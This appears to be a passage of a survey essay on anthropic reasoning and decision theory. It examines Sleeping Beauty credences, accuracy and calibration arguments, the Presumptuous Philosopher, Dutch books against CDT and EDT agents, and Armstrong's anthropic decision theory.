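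Requiring consistency over time might not favour EDT anyway. Recent charges that CDT and EDT are inconsistent rely on certain assumptions about belief. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, given those assumptions, every theory that satisfies two attractive principles has a similar problem. *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a sequence of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. Some followers of EDT are also vulnerable to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty cases.

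### Four meanings of "winning"

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that appeals to "winning" give little guidance about what to believe or do. They consider four things winning could mean: avoiding dominated strategies, doing well in the long run, having done well in the past, and recommending what already seems right.

Results about long-run performance often use *regret*, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best strategy available to her would have earned. Suppose a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Some methods of exploring guarantee that her average regret per round shrinks towards zero as she keeps playing. If her total regret after n rounds is √n dollars, for example, the average is $0.10 after 100 rounds and $0.01 after 10,000. Clifton and DiGiovanni also mention logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical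 claims. Its defenders rely on a similar guarantee that nobody can exploit it without limit.

These guarantees require feedback and many chances to try again. Clifton and DiGiovanni are concerned with decisions that could affect the very long-term future, where people don't observe the outcomes they ultimately care about and one mistake may be irreversible, leaving no chance to try another strategy. To learn from smaller, observable successes, people need assumptions about how those successes carry over to such decisions.

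When a predictor is involved, it is also unclear how to measure regret. Suppose two people play Newcomb's problem 100 times against a perfect predictor. The one-boxer makes $100 million. With the contents of her boxes held fixed, she would have made another $100,000 by two-boxing, so her regret is $1,000 per round. The two-boxer makes only $100,000 but has no regret, because one-boxing would have earned her nothing from the same boxes. If we let the predictions change with the strategy, the one-boxer has no regret and the two-boxer's regret is $999,000 per round. A proof that some method drives regret to zero doesn't settle which of these quantities matters.

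Past success is a reason to trust a method only if we expect whatever made it work to operate again. Going with one's gut may be a good way to judge people, since human psychology makes it unsurprising that such judgments are often accurate, but it is a poor way to pick stocks. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that we can't justify every belief about when success will carry over by citing the past success of our beliefs, because each justification would need another. At some point we need principles we accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

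People sometimes count it as winning when a theory gives the answer they already thought was right. Some reject a theory of belief, for instance, because it would leave them with no idea whether their efforts to do good will succeed. Clifton and DiGiovanni allow that such intuitions can be evidence about which acts have good consequences. But they think that if we reject a decision rule simply because it recommends an act we dislike, we are no longer judging acts by their consequences. This objection applies to people who say that only consequences matter. Someone who treats intuitions about cases as evidence about rationality itself could agree that they aren't judging acts by their consequences and still reject the rule.

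One reader of the post said he didn't know of anyone who claims that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell an agent what to do, and he faulted Clifton and DiGiovanni for not citing anyone who does. They answered that they had claimed only that arguments from dominated strategies are widely used, which is true of the literature on Dutch books. The objection weakens the post as a criticism of other people, but in making it the reader concedes that avoiding dominated strategies leaves much of what an agent should do undecided.

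Another reader argued that the prior in the theorems is more than a convenient way to describe behaviour. If an agent might have to bet on any question, and always bets in line with that prior, then it is hard to deny that the prior is among the beliefs she considers reasonable. That may be right, but it would show only that she is committed to some prior, and two agents with opposite priors could both meet the condition. A third reader said that winning depends mainly on noticing which situations are real, since an agent's way of choosing can determine whether she ever faces a given choice. Defining winning this way already means judging agents by their policies, which a causalist rejects.

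## Can accuracy or observation decide between anthropic frameworks?

Anthropic frameworks produce beliefs, so they could be scored by the accuracy of those beliefs instead of by what people earn by acting on them. Adherents of SIA and SSA both want true beliefs, so if one framework led to smaller errors, adherents of the other would seem to have no grounds for rejecting the score.

### Total and average error

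*Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (Kierland and Monton 2003) evaluates credences in the Sleeping Beauty problem by their accuracy. It measures a credence's error as the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If Beauty's credence in heads is p, her error is (1 − p)² if the coin landed heads and p² if it landed tails.

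Squaring the distance between a credence and the truth ensures that nobody can improve her expected score by misreporting her credence. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80% likely. If the score is the simple distance, she expects an error of 0.32 if she reports 80% and only 0.2 if she reports 100%. If the score is the squared distance, she expects 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.2 if she reports 100%, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

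Beauty has one credence to score on heads and two on tails, which leaves two ways of working out her expected error:

Expected total error: ½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p²

Expected average error: ½(1 − p)² + ½p²

The total is lowest when p is 1/3, and the average is lowest when p is 1/2:

| Credence in heads | Expected total error | Expected average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

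Kierland and Monton consider it permissible to minimise either the total or the average error of Beauty's opinions. Someone who minimises the total wants all her opinions to be accurate, including the one she has on the other day. Someone who minimises the average thinks she should care only about her current opinion. Since she doesn't know which awakening this is, her best estimate of that opinion's error is the average over the awakenings this might be.

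But caring only about her present opinion doesn't commit Beauty to 1/2. Let h be the probability, for her now, that the coin landed heads. The expected error of her present opinion is

h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p²

which is lowest when p equals h. Kierland and Monton use the coin's chance of landing heads, 1/2, and get 1/2 back. A thirder (someone who thinks Beauty's credence should be 1/3) would use 1/3 and get 1/3 back. The property that keeps forecasters honest also prevents the score from correcting the probability we started with.

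Kierland and Monton's treatment of a case with two people has the same problem. If the coin lands tails, God creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on an exact duplicate of Earth. The sums are the same as before, but they now think only the average is appropriate, because Beauty shouldn't sacrifice the accuracy of her own beliefs to improve someone else's. A thirder can agree and still think Beauty is probably in the world with two of her.

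"Average" is also ambiguous when the experiment is repeated. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach* considers two runs, one with heads and one with tails, which contain three awakenings. Dividing the total error, (1 − p)² + 2p², by three gives the average error per awakening, which is still lowest at p = 1/3. To get 1/2, we have to average within each run first, so that the two tails awakenings together count as much as the one heads awakening. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* disputes even the link between average accuracy and 1/2, and argues that a credence of 1/2 is dominated in average accuracy while a credence of 1/3 is not.

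### Judging Beauty's beliefs from Sunday

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks how Beauty should plan on Sunday to change her beliefs. This avoids the problem of which probability to start with, because everyone agrees that her credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2. If she cared only about how accurate she would be on Monday, she would plan to wake up certain that it was Monday. On tails, she would wake up with the same certainty on Tuesday and be badly wrong. Schwarz concludes that her accuracy at both tails awakenings must count.

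He gives the heads awakening a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening a weight of 1/4. With those weights, the most accurate plan is to wake up with a credence of 1/2 in heads and 3/4 in its being Monday. If each tails awakening had a weight of 1/2 instead, the best credence in heads would be 1/3.

To support averaging, Schwarz describes a man, Fred, whom a machine will scan, destroy and rebuild while he sleeps. It will build one copy if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If we add up the copies' accuracy, Fred should plan for every copy to be 2/3 confident in tails, although none of them will have learned anything relevant. Adding would also make someone who suspected that the universe keeps splitting into copies grow more confident of it simply by waiting. Schwarz finds this implausible, but he grants that accuracy alone can't show that it is wrong, because the dispute is about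 how to measure expected accuracy.

Averaging accuracy also goes wrong if it covers all your future beliefs. Suppose you will die soon after waking tomorrow if a coin lands heads, and live a long life if it lands tails. Your belief on waking would be nearly all of what you go on to believe in the short life, but only a tiny part of it in the long one. To maximize your average accuracy, you should therefore plan to wake up confident in heads. Schwarz instead averages only over the immediate results of a single change of belief.

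Schwarz also accepts that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports heads only to degree 1/3. He thinks rational beliefs must fit both a person's earlier beliefs and her present evidence, and that these requirements conflict in this case. People who think only present evidence matters will favour 1/3. He suspects this disagreement is about the nature of rationality, like the one over Newcomb's problem. If he is right, both sides can accept every calculation of expected error and still disagree about what Beauty should believe.

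### Calibration and Armstrong's two questions

We could also check whether credences match frequencies, instead of measuring the size of errors. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for instance, it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives rain a probability of 80%. She makes one forecast a day whether or not it rains, but Beauty makes an extra one on tails, so whether Beauty is calibrated again depends on whether we count awakenings or runs. Over 1,000 runs, the coin lands heads about 500 times and Beauty wakes about 1,500 times, so a credence of 1/3 in heads is calibrated per awakening and a credence of 1/2 is calibrated per run.

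Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier argued for an anthropic decision theory that does without anthropic probabilities, later concluded that the frameworks correctly answer different questions. Suppose that universes with one copy of you and universes with ten copies arise equally often. SIA gives the proportion of your copies that live in ten-copy universes, which is 10/11. SSA gives the proportion of universes containing you that have ten copies, which is 1/2.

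One objection is that Beauty is asking whether the coin landed heads in her current run, not how often it lands heads over a long series. To use either frequency as her answer, she has to decide whether to treat her situation as one of 1,500 awakenings or one of 1,000 runs, and thirders and halfers disagree about which to choose. Armstrong could reply that once she knows both frequencies there is nothing more to find out, and that which one she needs depends on what she will use it for. That would explain why both sides can calculate correctly, but thirders and halfers think there is a right credence even for someone who never acts on it.

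The choice between total and average error can be of different kinds. Anyone who only wants to know a frequency is choosing a question, and both answers are correct. If Beauty needs a single credence, then on Kierland and Monton's view she is choosing an epistemic aim. This involves values only in the wide sense, since she may want nothing except the truth. It involves values in the narrow sense when she cares about what her errors cause. In another of Kierland and Monton's examples, Beauty and her duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to their error. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has an ethical reason on Sunday to prefer that they have a credence of 1/3, whatever she thinks the truth-seeking credence is.

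Calibration doesn't always distinguish the frameworks, either. Imagine that 1,000 people go through the experiment in one building, each with her own coin. SIA gives each person a credence of 1/3, and SSA gives nearly the same credence if the reference class includes every awakening in the building. The two frameworks differ most when the number of observers in the whole world is uncertain, but in that case we can't check calibration by counting outcomes across many worlds.

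### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Nick Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a case of this kind. In it, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories of the universe that fit the existing evidence equally well, but the universe has a trillion times more observers under one theory than under the other. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, by SIA, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

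In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) gives a version of the presumptuous philosopher case with ten trillion intelligent species on one theory and ten on the other. He points out that the philosopher would ignore almost any experimental result. Even if an experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still consider the larger universe a million times more likely. A stronger result would hardly help, because the chance that someone faked or botched the experiment is surely greater than one in a trillion. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, the theories are equally likely before the experiment if the same share of observers has our evidence on each. Bostrom thinks the case shows that SIA is wrong, though Carlsmith and some others accept the philosopher's conclusion.

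Could calibration show whether the philosopher is right? Antony Lewis (2001), in *Comparing cosmological theories*, distinguishes uncertainty about chance from uncertainty about which theory is true. In his example, God tosses a fair coin to decide whether to create 10, 1,000 or an astronomically large number of observers. His rule assigns one number to heads, one to tails and one to a third result that can't occur, but we don't know which number goes with which result. How likely is he to create the largest number?

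- If we don't weight by observers, the answer is 1/3.
- If we weight by observers only across results that can occur, it is almost exactly 2/3, since there is a 1/3 chance that the largest number goes with the impossible result.
- If we weight by observers across everything we are uncertain about, as SIA does, it is almost exactly 1.

If God repeated the toss many times under the same rule, nearly all observers would belong to the largest population, provided that the result assigned to it was possible. If that result was impossible, no number of tosses would produce that population. So repetition supports the second answer but not the third. The physicists are in a similar position, because the universe described by a false theory never exists, however many times we imagine starting again. The philosopher's followers are either all right or all wrong, and there are no other universes in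 which to check how often people like them are right.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, compares the frameworks to rules for interpreting samples. Suppose a forest contains a pack of 5 wolves and a pack of 10, and you spot a wolf at random. It is twice as likely to come from the larger pack. But if the forest contains only one pack, equally likely to have 5 wolves or 10, and you were going to be shown a wolf in either case, seeing one gives you no evidence about the pack's size. Burock thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher's situation is like the second case. A supporter of SIA would reply that, although you were guaranteed to see a wolf, you were not guaranteed to exist on both theories. We could find out how a wolf was sampled, but nobody sampled the observers, so there is no procedure to investigate.

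### Testing the assumption together with the theory

In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argue that it is a mistake to reason as if we had been selected at random. They imagine one theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and another on which none do. Suppose the first theory predicts nine Jovians for every human. If we reason as if drawn at random from all intelligent beings in the solar system, our being human is ten times as likely on the second theory. We would then have strong evidence against Jovians without looking at Jupiter, which they consider absurd. They say that anyone who favours theories on which humans are typical should do so openly, by giving those theories a higher prior probability.

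In the same paper, they propose to test a theory only by the probability it gives to our data occurring at least once. This causes trouble in a large universe. Suppose a laboratory gets a result that would occur by accident only 1% of the time if a certain theory were true. If 1,000 laboratories run the same experiment, the chance that at least one gets this result by accident is over 99.99%, so the fact that someone got it is hardly any evidence against the theory. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) objects that the proposal would end experimental science, because we could never reject a theory without knowing how many other laboratories there were. It defends the assumption that we are typical on the grounds that science has succeeded by relying on that assumption.

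Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, answer this problem by making the assumption about which observer we are part of what we test. A physical theory T might predict many exact copies of all our data without implying which copy is us. They therefore add a *xerographic distribution*, written ξ, which gives the probability that we are each copy, or each member of some wider class. Observation tests T and ξ together:

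P(T, ξ | data) ∝ P(data | T, ξ) × P(T) × P(ξ)

They illustrate the idea with a universe that goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles with an observer in each, and we see red. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only 10 are. The probability of our data depends on what we assume about ourselves:

| | All 100 cycles red | 10 of 100 cycles red |
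|---|---|---|
| We are typical of all observers | 1 | 0.1 |
| We are typical of observers who see red | 1 | 1 |

If we are certain of the first assumption, our observation favours the all-red theory by ten to one. If we are certain of the second, it favours neither. If we give both assumptions and both theories equal priors, the all-red theory has a posterior probability of 2/3.1, or about 65%. So we need P(ξ), a prior probability for each assumption about who we are, to work out how much our data favour the all-red theory. The data can change these probabilities, but not always in a useful way. On the theory with 10 red cycles, our observation is ten times as probable under the second assumption as under the first. As Srednicki and Hartle note, this is trivial, because the second assumption already includes the fact that we see red.

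Predictions of new data are a better test. In *The Xerographic Distribution*, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) consider a theory that predicts one ordinary observer with our memories and a vast number of "Boltzmann brains", chance fluctuations with the same memories. If we are equally likely to be any of them, our experience should become chaotic at once. It is still orderly a few seconds later, so we can reject that combination of theory and assumption. If we assume instead that we are the ordinary observer, the same theory passes the test.

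But we can't tell from the failed prediction whether to give up the theory or the assumption that we are typical. Some cosmologists always keep the assumption and reject the theory. Srednicki and Hartle see no fundamental justification for that policy. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) identifies this problem as an example of the Duhem–Quine thesis, the view that experiments test groups of hypotheses and never one alone. It adds that if we insist on assuming we are typical, we may end up with a combination of theory and assumption that the data support less well. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) points out that combinations with different assumptions can also make the same prediction, in which case testing that prediction can't decide between them.

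Researchers even disagree about how to calculate the probability of the data. On the theory with 10 red cycles, it is certain that someone sees red and certain that someone sees blue, so the two probabilities add up to 2. *Typicality Defended* (2007) argues that the probabilities of all possible observations must add up to 1. If they do, and every cycle counts equally, red has a probability of 0.1 and blue 0.9. This calculation favours theories on which our observations are typical. Observing more cycles wouldn't settle which calculation is right.

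The proposal also doesn't resolve the Presumptuous Philosopher case. The distribution ξ spreads probability over the observers within a universe, while SIA also favours universes with more observers. Suppose two theories differ only in how many copies of us they predict, and all the copies will see the same things. If we are equally likely to be any copy, both theories make the same predictions about what we will see. In this scheme, a follower of SIA would have to put her preference for the larger universe into the prior P(T), and no later observation would count for or against it.

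### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Radford Neal prefers to avoid any assumption about which observer we are. Bostrom compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a choice of reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and so shouldn't affect what we believe about facts. His alternative, *full non-indexical conditioning*, uses everything a person remembers, but only as evidence that someone has those memories, not as evidence about which observer that person is.

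When Beauty wakes, she notices many trivial things, such as a fly crawling up the wall. Let ε be the tiny chance that any given awakening includes exactly the experiences she is having. The probability that at least one awakening includes them is ε on heads and 1 − (1 − ε)², or almost 2ε, on tails. Tails is therefore about twice as likely as heads, and her credence in heads should be about 1/3.

Neal checks this answer by adding a prince who wakes on both days whichever way the coin lands. If the prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, since she had a 1/2 chance of being awake with him if the coin landed heads and was certain to be awake if it landed tails. Beauty can discuss everything with him and has the same information, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree. A halfer such as Schwarz could reply that the two had different beliefs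 on Sunday about how often they would wake, and that this difference still matters.

Neal's method depends on the awakenings being different. Suppose they are identical except for some random details, each of which could go either of two ways. After Beauty has noticed k of them, her credence in heads is

1 / (3 − 2⁻ᵏ)

Her credence is 1/2 before she notices any details, 0.4 after one and about 0.36 after two, and it approaches 1/3 as she notices more. She knows in advance that it will fall whatever the details turn out to be, and Armstrong objects to this kind of predictable change. A real person would notice so much at once that her credence would be very close to 1/3 from the start.

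Very large universes pose a more serious difficulty. Suppose the chance that any given observer has exactly your memories is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If one theory predicts 10²⁰ observers and another predicts 10³², someone with your memories is a trillion times more likely to exist under the second, and Neal's method agrees with SIA. But if the theories predict 10¹²⁰ and 10¹³² observers, someone with your memories is practically certain to exist under both, so the method no longer favours either.

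In universes that large, the method also stops us from learning from experiments. Whichever theory is true, for every possible result, someone remembers getting it, so the fact that someone remembers your result isn't evidence for anything. Neal therefore recommends considering only universes too small to be likely to contain two observers with identical memories, and he warns against trusting thought experiments that involve larger ones. He accepts favoring the theory with more observers when the theories differ in the density of observers, but thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher case supports no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe.

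Srednicki and Hartle study the universes that Neal sets aside, those that contain copies of us, because many cosmological models predict them. To learn from an experiment in such a universe, we have to treat the result as ours, which requires some assumption about which copy we are.

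## Do bets test anthropic frameworks, or the values of the bettor?

If someone will pay up to $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, she presumably thinks rain is about 70% likely. Sleeping Beauty's bets might likewise settle whether her credence in heads should be 1/3 or 1/2, since the wrong credence ought to cost her money. But what Beauty will pay for a ticket also depends on her decision theory and her goals.

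### Four packages and one ticket

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to buy at price x, she loses x on heads, but on tails she buys twice and gains 2(1 − x). On Sunday, before the toss, the policy is therefore worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She breaks even at a price of 2/3, or about $0.67.

When she wakes, a follower of CDT considers only the ticket in front of her, because buying it doesn't cause her to buy one on the other day. If her credence in heads is h, she will pay up to 1 − h. A follower of EDT treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other awakening, when she has exactly the same information. If she wants as much money as possible in total, she counts the profit on tails twice. The most she will pay is the x for which

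h × (−x) + (1 − h) × 2(1 − x) = 0

The highest prices are:

| | Credence in heads 1/3 | Credence in heads 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| EDT | 4/5 | 2/3 |

Because she buys twice on tails, tails should count for twice as much as heads. Two of the four combinations of credence and decision theory therefore match the Sunday price: a thirder who follows CDT doubles the probability of tails relative to heads, and a halfer who follows EDT doubles the profit. A thirder who follows EDT doubles both, and so bets as if her credence in heads were 1/5. A halfer who follows CDT doubles neither.

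A bookie can exploit anyone whose price for a tails ticket, on waking, isn't 2/3 of its payout. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes bets that Christopher Hitchcock devised in 2004 against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay $15 for a ticket worth $30 on tails. At each awakening, she can pay $10 for a ticket worth $20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT thinks these prices are fair, and a tiny discount would make her want the tickets. If she buys them all, she pays $25 and gets back $20 on heads, and pays $35 and gets back $30 on tails. A halfer who follows EDT refuses the second kind of ticket, because when she wakes she expects buying it to make her $10 on heads but cost her $20 on tails.

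Thirders who follow EDT have the opposite problem. DiGiovanni's 2024 post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends them and sets out a Dutch book against them by the philosopher Briggs. Leaving out the small sweeteners, Beauty makes an even bet of $15 on heads on Sunday, and at each awakening she pays $20 for a ticket worth $25 on tails, which is exactly 4/5 of what the ticket could pay. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20. On tails she loses $15 and makes $5 on each of two tickets, so she ends up $5 poorer either way.

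In 2010, Briggs offered a proof that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books, in the original Sleeping Beauty problem and in variants of it. If this is right, betting losses don't show which credence is correct, because a follower of CDT can use them to argue for 1/3 and a follower of EDT can use them to argue for 1/2.

### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer describes a case in which she doesn't. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she remembers nothing of Monday. A fair coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair toss determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

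On Sunday, Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if the second coin says "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if the second coin says "opposite". The four combinations of tosses are equally likely, and if she buys every ticket her results are:

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
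| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Sunday ticket | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Tickets on waking | −$24 | +$18 | +$18 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four combinations include a white room, and each includes exactly one, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. Beauty is therefore 2/3 confident that the second coin came up "opposite". A follower of CDT values the ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and won't pay $24 for it. A follower of EDT reasons that if she buys in the white room, she would also buy in the black one, because the two situations are symmetric. She expects to gain 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she buys.

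Conitzer explains her mistake as a kind of selection bias. A purchase in a black room loses money only if the tosses were black and grey, and waking in a white room has ruled that out. She therefore counts the profits from buying in black rooms but not the losses.

A halfer could avoid this problem by choosing an unusual reference class. If her class included awakenings in white and black rooms but not in grey ones, her credence in "opposite" would fall to 1/2, and she would expect the ticket to lose her $3. Conitzer finds it hard to see any reason to choose that class other than the bets on offer.

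The loss also depends on her goals. If she cared only about the money she makes at the present awakening, she would expect to lose $2 on the ticket and refuse it, even if she followed EDT.

### Betting without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out what Beauty should pay without giving her any credence on waking. He uses only what halfers and thirders agree about: the coin is fair, her awakenings are identical and so will lead to the same choice, and she has certain goals. He relies on three principles:

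1. An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self will forget the commitment or have different preferences.
2. How a problem came about doesn't matter. If identical agents face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide the same way.
3. If two situations allow the same combinations of linked decisions, and each combination is worth the same to each agent in both, the agents should decide the same way in both.

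The first principle covers the usual story, in which Beauty can choose a policy on Sunday. If she adds up the gains of all her awakenings, the policy is worth 1 − 3x/2, as before, and she pays up to 2/3. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, buying twice on tails is no better than buying once. The policy is then worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she pays up to 1/2. The first price looks like SIA and the second like SSA, but both agents use the same probability of 1/2 for the coin.

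The second principle extends these results to a version where no Beauty exists on Sunday and the coin determines whether a machine creates one person or two.

An agent who cares about averages also has to decide whom to include in them. Suppose she averages over her awakenings and eight other people who gain nothing. If the coin lands tails, her two purchases raise the average by 2(1 − x)/10, and if it lands heads, her one purchase lowers it by x/9. She breaks even when x is 9/14, which is the credence in tails that SSA gave when eight ordinary waking moments joined the reference class. As she includes more people, her break-even price approaches 2/3. Armstrong sees a close analogy between choosing a reference class and choosing whom to care about.

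Selfish agents are harder to deal with, because they can have identical characters and still want different things, each wanting the money for herself. Armstrong uses the version with the machine and calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates one of them, with equal chances, and tails creates both. Sleeping Beauty might be selfish in either of two ways:

| | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
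|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If she is physically selfish, she cares only about this particular person, so she is indifferent to what Snow White loses in a world without her. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whoever has her mind when there is only one such person. Armstrong needs the third principle to get these prices. He admits that a causalist could object, because linking the agents' decisions seems to assume EDT. He replies that all selfish agents would benefit if everyone followed the principle. A causalist can agree and still not follow it herself, just as she can defect against her twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

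For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong introduces a *self-confirming linking*, a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true if both hold it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "We will decide alike" can be such a belief, because two similar agents who believe it will both cooperate. "We will decide differently" can't be, because both would react to it in the same way. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory acts on such a belief when dealing with anyone who would do the same. Armstrong claims only that following this theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

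### The Doomsday Argument and the Presumptuous Philosopher

The Doomsday Argument uses SSA to predict that humanity will probably die out soon. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, which seem equally likely at first. If I am a random member of the whole human race, my chance of having exactly my place in the birth order is a thousand times higher if the total is 200 billion. So I should be about 99.9% confident in the smaller total. The argument fails under SIA because the larger total also contains a thousand times as many people I might have been, which cancels this effect.

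Armstrong turns this into a choice between two tickets. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if some unrelated event happens. Both events have probability p. The population will reach Ω if humanity survives and only ω if it doesn't. To someone who wants to raise average welfare, the tickets are worth:

Survival ticket: p / Ω

Unrelated ticket: p × [p / Ω + (1 − p) / ω]

The unrelated ticket is worth more because it can pay out in the smaller population, where a pound raises the average more. With p = 1/2 and the populations above, it is worth about 500 times as much. She thinks survival is as likely as not, though an onlooker might conclude that she expects humanity to die out. Someone who adds up welfare would value the two tickets equally.

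Armstrong treats the Presumptuous Philosopher the same way. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger universe contains a trillion trillion. If he wants to maximize the philosophers' total winnings, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, because everyone like him makes the same bet and they all win if they are right. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, but this is true only of a psychologically selfish one. By Armstrong's own reasoning about Beauty, a physically selfish philosopher would bet like the altruist.

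These results explain why someone might bet as if doom were near or the universe were huge, but they don't show that the Doomsday Argument is wrong about how likely extinction is. Armstrong's calculation starts from the ordinary probability p, which supporters of the argument think we should revise.

### Is the disagreement about values?

Armstrong concludes that whether agents behave in line with SIA or SSA depends on how much copies value each other's goals. The forum post *anthropic probabilities and cost functions* goes further and claims there are no anthropic probabilities until we specify some preferences. A probability is supposed to measure how often I should expect to see a certain kind of event, but when I have copies, it isn't clear whether "I" means me, all of us, or some weighted average.

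One reply is that every decision depends on values. Suppose Anna has to guess the result of a coin toss. If she correctly guesses heads, she gets $100. If she correctly guesses tails, two strangers get $100 each. She should guess heads if she is selfish and tails if she cares about everyone equally, but nobody would say that the probability of heads depends on her values. Likewise, Beauty's betting price can change with her goals without her credence changing too.

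Armstrong's side can answer that Anna's case has an independent check, since the coin lands heads in half of the tosses whatever she cares about. In Beauty's case, the frequency depends on whether we count runs or awakenings, and Dutch books don't settle which to count. Armstrong considers this one of the strongest reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool here. But someone who thinks that Beauty's evidence supports one particular credence won't accept that that credence must show up in her bets.

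### Should beliefs fit a decision theory?

If betting well requires the right pairing, people could choose their anthropic framework to suit their decision theory. The forum post *Anthropics* does this, favoring SSA with a minimal reference class over SIA because that version of SSA works well with theories like EDT. A minimal reference class includes only observers with exactly one's present evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, instead starts with the credence. He argues for 1/2 on other grounds and concludes that CDT is inappropriate for the Sleeping Beauty problem, which leaves thirders open to a Dutch book.

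DiGiovanni rejects choosing beliefs in this way. He defends combining EDT with SIA, or with SSA and a broad reference class, even though such combinations lead Beauty to pay too much for her ticket. Critics say they count the same copies twice. DiGiovanni discusses an example from Paul Christiano in which someone checks a mathematical statement on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each initially think the statement is 50% likely to be true, and exactly one of their calculators gives the wrong answer. If the statement is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, one does. All the copies want the group to win as much as possible.

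A copy who sees "true" and updates on it is 99% confident in the statement. If she follows EDT, she also expects 99 copies to win if it is true and only one to lose if it is false. She would therefore risk up to $9,801 to win $1, even though, judged before anyone sees a result, the group breaks even at $99. A follower of EDT who uses a minimal reference class bets correctly, risking up to $99. But her credence stays at 50% even after a reliable calculator has confirmed the statement, because someone was certain to see "true" whether or not it was true. Her bets look sensible, but it is much less clear that a 50% credence is.

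DiGiovanni responds to the Dutch book by arguing that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she should judge the second bet by what she believes when she wakes. He compares this to the claim that an agent in counterfactual mugging should pay if she could have committed herself beforehand, but not if she was "born into" the problem. One might object that if Beauty would commit to ignoring her updated beliefs, she doesn't really hold them. He replies that EDT tells her to choose the best available act, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable.

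He also argues that refusing to update doesn't guarantee good bets. Conitzer's rooms are one example, and another uses Carlsmith's red jackets, which go to one person in ten on heads and to all ten on tails. Suppose God offers everyone in red a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Beforehand, each person has a 0.05 chance of getting heads and a red jacket, and a 0.5 chance of getting tails and a red jacket, so the bet is worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to her. A person in red who uses a minimal reference class still gives heads a probability of 1/2, because someone was certain to be in red. If she cares only about her own money, she expects to gain $2 and accepts. Someone who updates gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses. So the framework that EDT needs in order to bet well depends on whether the agent is selfish.

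DiGiovanni's main complaint is that the critics' approach to forming beliefs is "bizarrely ad hoc". Someone unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT would have to adjust her opinion about a coin to match her opinion about rational choice. If she stopped caring about her copies, she would have to adjust it again. He can't think of any other subject in which beliefs about the world should depend on a person's decision theory or values.

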